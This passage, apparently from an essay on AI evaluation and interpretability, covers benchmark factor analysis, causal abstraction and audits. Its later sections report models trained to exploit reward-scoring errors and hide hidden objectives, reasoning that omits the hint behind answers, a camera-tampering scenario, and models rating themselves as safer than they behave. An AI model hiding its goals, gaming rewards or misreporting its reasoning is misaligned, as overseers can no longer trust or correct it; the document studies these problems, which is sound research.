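Accuracy did not improve on a different test with detective stories. That comparison is weak, because Olmo 3 scored only 28% on the test, and guessing would give about 24%. But the result suggests a third possibility besides recalling answers and having a general ability. The model may have learned a method that works for this benchmark's type of question and for little else. It would do well on reworded MuSR questions and on new ones with different answers, so neither change in the pencil example would reveal this.

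### One general ability or many small ones

Language models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in schoolchildren's marks in 1904 and attributed it to a single general ability. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern could arise without one.

In Thomson's model, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random half of them. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, each with a variance of 1 across the people or models tested, and a test score is the sum of the 500 elements it uses. The variance of each score is then 500. Two tests have 250 elements in common on average, so their covariance is about 250 and their expected correlation is

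250/500 = 0.5

In Spearman's account, each standardised score combines the general ability *g* with a part *e* that is specific to the test:

score = 0.707*g* + 0.707*e*

The number 0.707 is the test's loading, which measures how strongly the score depends on *g*. Two tests share only *g*, so their correlation is 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5. The two accounts predict the same correlation for every pair of tests, however many tests there are. In Thomson's model the overlap between tests varies by chance, but with 1,000 elements this typically changes a correlation by less than 0.02.

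An intervention could distinguish between the two accounts. If training improved all 500 elements behind one test by the same amount, the score on every other test would rise about half as much, because each uses about half of those elements. In Spearman's account, training that improves *g* raises all the scores equally, and training that improves only *e* leaves the other tests unchanged. The flat result on the detective stories would fit an improvement in *e* if the model's score had not been so close to guessing.

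Several researchers have applied factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work, to language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, on which larger models tended to score higher. They left open whether this factor reflects something like intelligence or only acquired knowledge and skill. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

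Factor analysis describes how scores vary *between* models, so neither result gives the number of mechanisms inside a model. The number of factors also depends on which models and tests the analyst includes. Two abilities that share no mechanism can still improve together from one model to the next, because developers usually train larger models on more data of every kind. Many public models are also modified copies of one another, so they are not independent observations.

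Naming a factor "reasoning" also assumes that the underlying tests measure reasoning. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined what they measured, chose their tasks and scored the answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

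### Near-equal scores with different internal profiles

Researchers with access to a model's internals can measure more than its answers. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, did this for eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model ordinary text prompts and calculated three numbers. The entropy floor is the lowest average uncertainty the model reaches about the next word fragment. The effective rank and the participation ratio both describe how widely the model's activations, the numbers it computes in a layer, spread over the available dimensions. The participation ratio is

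PR = (Σλᵢ)² / (*K* Σλᵢ²)

where the λᵢ are the variances of the activations along *K* perpendicular directions. With four directions and equal variances, PR is 1. If all the variance lies along one direction, PR is 0.25.

Models with similar scores often had different profiles. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B scored about the same on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B's activations were much more concentrated. Two LLaMA models differed by only 0.2 points on an instruction-following test, yet the smaller one had a higher entropy floor. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that such models use "distinct internal strategies".

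The measurements don't support that conclusion, because all three are aggregates over many prompts and none shows what would happen if part of the model changed. Anyone who can see the probabilities a model gives to the next word fragment can calculate the entropy floor, so it isn't an internal measurement.

The participation ratio can also change when the computation does not. Multiplying one dimension of the last layer by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten leaves every output the same, as with rescaling in a ReLU network. But the variance along that dimension becomes 100 times as large, and in the example with four equal variances PR falls from 1 to 0.27. Conversely, two models could carry out different computations and have the same participation ratio.

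A profile could still be useful if it predicted behaviour that scores do not. Only one of the nine correlations between the three numbers and three benchmarks was statistically significant. But with eight models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to be significant, and seven of the nine were between −0.65 and −0.75. The study is too small to show whether the profiles contain much information beyond the scores.

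Models with a lower entropy floor tended to score better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common misconceptions, with a correlation of −0.80. After the researchers controlled for model size, the correlation shrank to −0.29 and was no longer significant. To show that two models use different mechanisms, researchers would have to intervene on the models' parts, as they do in circuit analysis.

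### Ranking and forecasting without a mechanism

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that whether good test results carry over to real use depends on whether the model has learned the intended mechanism, and that behavioural tests cannot establish this. Their warning is fair for unfamiliar situations and for systems that can recognise a test. But a forecast needs only a stable relation between the score and the outcome being predicted, much as the model of rat cells could predict well even though its parameters were poorly known.

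Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that a few common factors summarise the benchmark results of about 100 public models well. They used these factors to predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks, and report that simpler tests accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks. Such predictions can work whether the factors are single abilities, as Spearman thought, or sums of many small ones, as in Thomson's model. They would stop working if developers began to train specifically for the simpler tests, because scores on those tests would rise without the models improving on the harder tasks.

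Rankings can also hold when a benchmark is nearly saturated. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues measured 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 87.2% for Haiku 5.5, with 95% intervals far apart. The intervals for Kimi K3 (97.5%) and GPT-6 Astra (96.9%) overlap, so the order of those two is uncertain.

A ranking applies only to the mix of tasks behind it. On the full set of 642 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.2%. On a selection of 51 hard tasks, Gemini solved 30 and Sonnet solved 45. Dan and colleagues ran the two models with different supporting software, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, a company with mostly hard tasks that looked only at the overall score would have chosen the system that did worse on hard tasks.

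## Evidence from inside the model and its own ambiguities

Anyone with a copy of a network's weights can record every number it computes and change any of them while it runs. Doing so can distinguish systems that give identical answers, such as the two vote-reading systems described earlier, where one copied the first vote and the other compared the first two. In larger networks, researchers first have to work out what the numbers mean, and several interpretations can pass the same tests.

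### Reading a value and changing it

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. Suppose both vote systems contain a unit that records whether the first two votes agree, but no other part of the copying system uses that unit. A probe would detect agreement perfectly in both systems. This correlation shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 in which researchers looked for information such as sentence length and grammatical categories inside language networks.

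Activation patching is an intervention in which the researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then runs the base again with one internal value replaced by the value from the source. Suppose the base votes are "yes, yes, yes" and the source votes are "yes, no, yes". Both systems normally answer yes to each input. If the researcher copies the agreement unit's value from the source into the base, the comparing system now answers no, the opposite of the base's second vote, while the copying system still answers yes.

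*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe tests only the first condition. The patch above tests the other two, because it gives the agreement unit a false value and the comparing system acts on that value.

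A circuit is a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself. Researchers judge a circuit by its error, the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's.

Causal abstraction compares the network with a complete algorithm. Researchers pair each variable of the algorithm with a part of the network, make matching changes to both, and check whether the outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these changes for which they do.

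One common test task shows two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm calculates *B*₁ (whether the first pair matches) and *B*₂ (whether the second does), then compares them. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network in which no separate groups of neurons behaved like *B*₁ and *B*₂, but combinations of neurons did. Rotating the layer's coordinates was enough to find them.

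### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether these criteria leave only one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could check every candidate.

Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which had learned XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm can compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another can check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and return 1 if it finds either.

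In one search, Méloux and colleagues first ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value followed from the interpretations of the neurons before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

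In the other search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. They found 159 different matches with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

A single neuron can be ambiguous. If it adds two binary inputs, *a* and *b*, its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true". Both readings fit every input, but they lead to different readings of the neurons that follow.

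When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

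Some of this abundance comes from the criteria. If a perfect circuit is given an extra connection that never affects its answer, the result is another perfect circuit, which counts separately. Running a circuit alone shows that it can compute XOR, but not that the full network depends on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require researchers to justify whatever they leave out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

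### When the map does the computing

In causal abstraction, a map translates the network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. If the map is complicated enough, it can perform a computation that the network doesn't.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example with the two pairs of shapes. One unit, *D*₁, records whether the first pair matches, and another, *D*₂, calculates the final answer directly from all four shapes. The output copies *D*₂, and nothing uses *D*₁.

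| First pair | Second pair | *D*₁ | *D*₂ (the output) | Are *D*₁ and *D*₂ equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Match | Differ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Differ | Match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Differ | Differ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is always 1 when the second pair matches, so it equals *B*₂, although no unit in the circuit calculates *B*₂. A researcher could therefore take *D*₁ as *B*₁ and "*D*₁ equals *D*₂" as *B*₂. Under this mapping, starting in the first row and changing *B*₁ to 0 while keeping *B*₂ at 1 means setting both *D*₁ and *D*₂ to 0 in the circuit. The output changes to 0, as the algorithm predicts, but only because the mapping requires changing *D*₂ too, since changing *D*₁ alone would have had no effect.

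Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, whether this circuit implements the two-step algorithm depends on which maps one allows between the circuit and the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak conditions and with no limit on the map, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. The most important conditions are that, in every layer, different inputs produce different activations and some activations would produce each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then use the activations to identify the input, calculate what the algorithm would have calculated, and choose new activations that lead to the required output.

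They also trained such maps on real networks. On the shapes task, flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% even when the networks had random weights. Another test used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Anna". The candidate algorithm identifies which person is giving and outputs the other person's name. The maps reached an IIA of 100% for models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

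### Restrictions that restore some content

Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This rules out the match in the table above, because with a linear map, the effect of a patch on the activations depends only on the difference between the source and the base. Changing *B*₁ from 1 to 0 would have to lower *D*₂ from 1 to 0 in the first row but raise it from 0 to 1 in the second, and the same difference can't produce both changes.

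In the experiments with names, linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only for the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's performance. But sometimes their IIA was higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task itself. Restricting the maps to linear ones also assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found exceptions.

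Another restriction is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data and apply it to new cases.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can create a false connection. Suppose a language model continues "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are". Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections doesn't change the model's behaviour. Suppose this neuron is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". The model writes "are" only when its own coordinate for number is above zero, and that coordinate is −1 for both subjects because both are singular.

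Patching along the diagonal between the two coordinates moves each by half the difference in gender. A patch from "the woman" into "the man" raises the gender neuron from −2 to 0 and the number coordinate from −1 to 1, and the model outputs "are". The model seems to use gender to choose the verb, although nothing in it reads the gender neuron. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks (2026)* requires linear maps that never lengthen a vector, but such a limit would not exclude this example, which needs only a rotation.

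The researchers found a less artificial case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1% of the time. The model has to carry a one in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11. Patching only the carry from the second sum into the first should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81. Using a linear map, the researchers found two dimensions in which such patches often had the predicted effect.

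But removing those two dimensions hardly affected the model's addition: accuracy was 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two dimensions at random. With random digits, about 45% of sums involve a carry, so a model that lost its only record of the carry should have done much worse. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence against the proposed mechanism but not proof. The researchers also found that the direction separating sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For a genuine feature, whether a subject is singular or plural, the two directions could be aligned.

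### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Explanations at different levels can all be true, as with the clock and pizza procedures for addition. This resolves less of the ambiguity in the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at a single level. Some of those explanations may still be compatible. A neuron that adds two inputs carries information about both OR and AND. The explanations conflict only over which of the two the later neurons use, and intervening on those neurons might settle that.

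Researchers also don't need a unique explanation if all the surviving explanations give the same answer to their question, which is the idea behind partial identification. This argument came up in a dispute described by Méloux and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues had warned that a patch can work by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that researchers can still use explanations found by patching to predict and manipulate the network.

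That reply is reasonable for someone who only wants to steer the model with the same kind of patch, but not for someone who wants to disable a mechanism. Although the two dimensions in Llama could control the answer to a sum, removing them would not have stopped the model from carrying.

The Llama example also shows which further tests are useful. The map had already passed tests on sums outside its training data, so more patches of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. Removing the dimensions, a different intervention, was useful because the explanations predicted different results for it.

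### Two reasons for the same output

Even someone who understands every step of a program may not know why it gave a particular answer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether we can always distinguish two possible reasons for the same answer without an impractical amount of computation, using tests for prime numbers as his example.

The Fermat test checks whether *a*^(*n*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, where *a* is a chosen number smaller than *n*. Every prime passes, but some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass whenever *a* and *n* have no common factor. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

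The program for the Fermat test is short and anyone can read it, but its result doesn't show whether *n* is prime or a Carmichael number. The intermediate steps can help. With *a* = 2, one can calculate 2³⁵ and then square it four times to reach 2⁵⁶⁰. After division by 561, the remainders are

263, 166, 67, 1, 1

If *n* is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. Here the square of 67 leaves 1 when divided by 561, so 561 cannot be prime. The calculation already contained this evidence, but mathematicians turned evidence of this kind into a reliable test only in the 1970s, more than three centuries after Fermat.

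Christiano worries about an AI system that predicts what cameras will show. It might predict a reassuring picture because everything will be fine, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. If these two cases are as hard to tell apart as primes and Carmichael numbers once were, having the system's weights would not be enough to distinguish them. Good tests for primes now exist, and Christiano knew of no clear case that still lacks an efficient test. But the absence of a known case is weak evidence that an efficient test always exists.

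### Blind audits

Auditors usually have the more practical aim of finding out whether a model has a tendency its developers would object to. Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors can do this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring system that had rewarded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

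Three teams had both the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and failed to find it. The successful teams combined methods such as analyzing the model's internal features, searching the training data and trying unusual prompts.

This is good evidence that more access helps, but it doesn't show how much the internals contributed. No team had the weights without the training data, and that data included documents describing the scoring errors. Separating the two effects would require giving some teams only the weights and others only the data.

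*AuditBench* (2026) compared tools more directly, using 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An automated investigator examined the models with different sets of tools. Internal tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model, especially those that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some internal tools that worked well alone did not help the investigator. The result applies to behaviours that a suitable prompt can bring out, and may not hold for those triggered by a cue the investigator does not suspect.

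### A model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is an output, but it can also be part of the mechanism, because the model reads it while producing the rest. Researchers can test whether the text gives the real reason for an answer by changing something in the input that affects that answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the models argued for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

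Reasoning that mentions something suspicious can be much more informative than reasoning that doesn't. GPT-5.2's remark about version 4.1 of a software project was good evidence that it remembered the project, but it might also have remembered the project without making such a remark.

### Asking a model to predict itself

One could also ask a model directly how it would behave. A correct answer might come from the model's knowledge of its own tendencies or from its general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) describes a study designed to separate these explanations.

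The researchers used nine behavioural evaluations and twelve models, counting versions with and without written reasoning separately. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, with a separate rate for each of many school and university subjects. They then asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the actual rates. For comparison, they asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general" and used other models' answers and behaviour as predictions.

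| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its answers about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answers about itself, given records of its past behaviour | 0.19 |
| Its answers about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
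| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking models about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour about as well as asking them about themselves (0.28 against 0.24, a difference within the margin of error), so the 0.24 may not reflect self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, and the answers fitted the model's own behaviour hardly better than that of the others (0.27 against 0.25). When a model and a separate model both read records of the first model's past behaviour, the separate model made better predictions, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19.

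These averages include evaluations in which models had little to know about themselves. On general knowledge questions, models mostly had difficulty with the same subjects, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. Models differed much more in two evaluations of whether they followed a company's rules while using tools. In those, questions about the model itself did somewhat better than questions about AI agents in general (correlations of 0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). These weak correlations may be noise, but they come from the evaluations in which self-knowledge would be easiest to detect.

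The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was to lower its predictions on evaluations where a high rate is harmful. Models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description of the situation, and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. The larger models from leading companies were not detectably better at predicting themselves than the smaller ones.

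Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves by training them on records of their own behaviour. The models' predictions about themselves improved for the kinds of questions in the training data, but the training also changed how they behaved, so the predictions partly described their behaviour before training.
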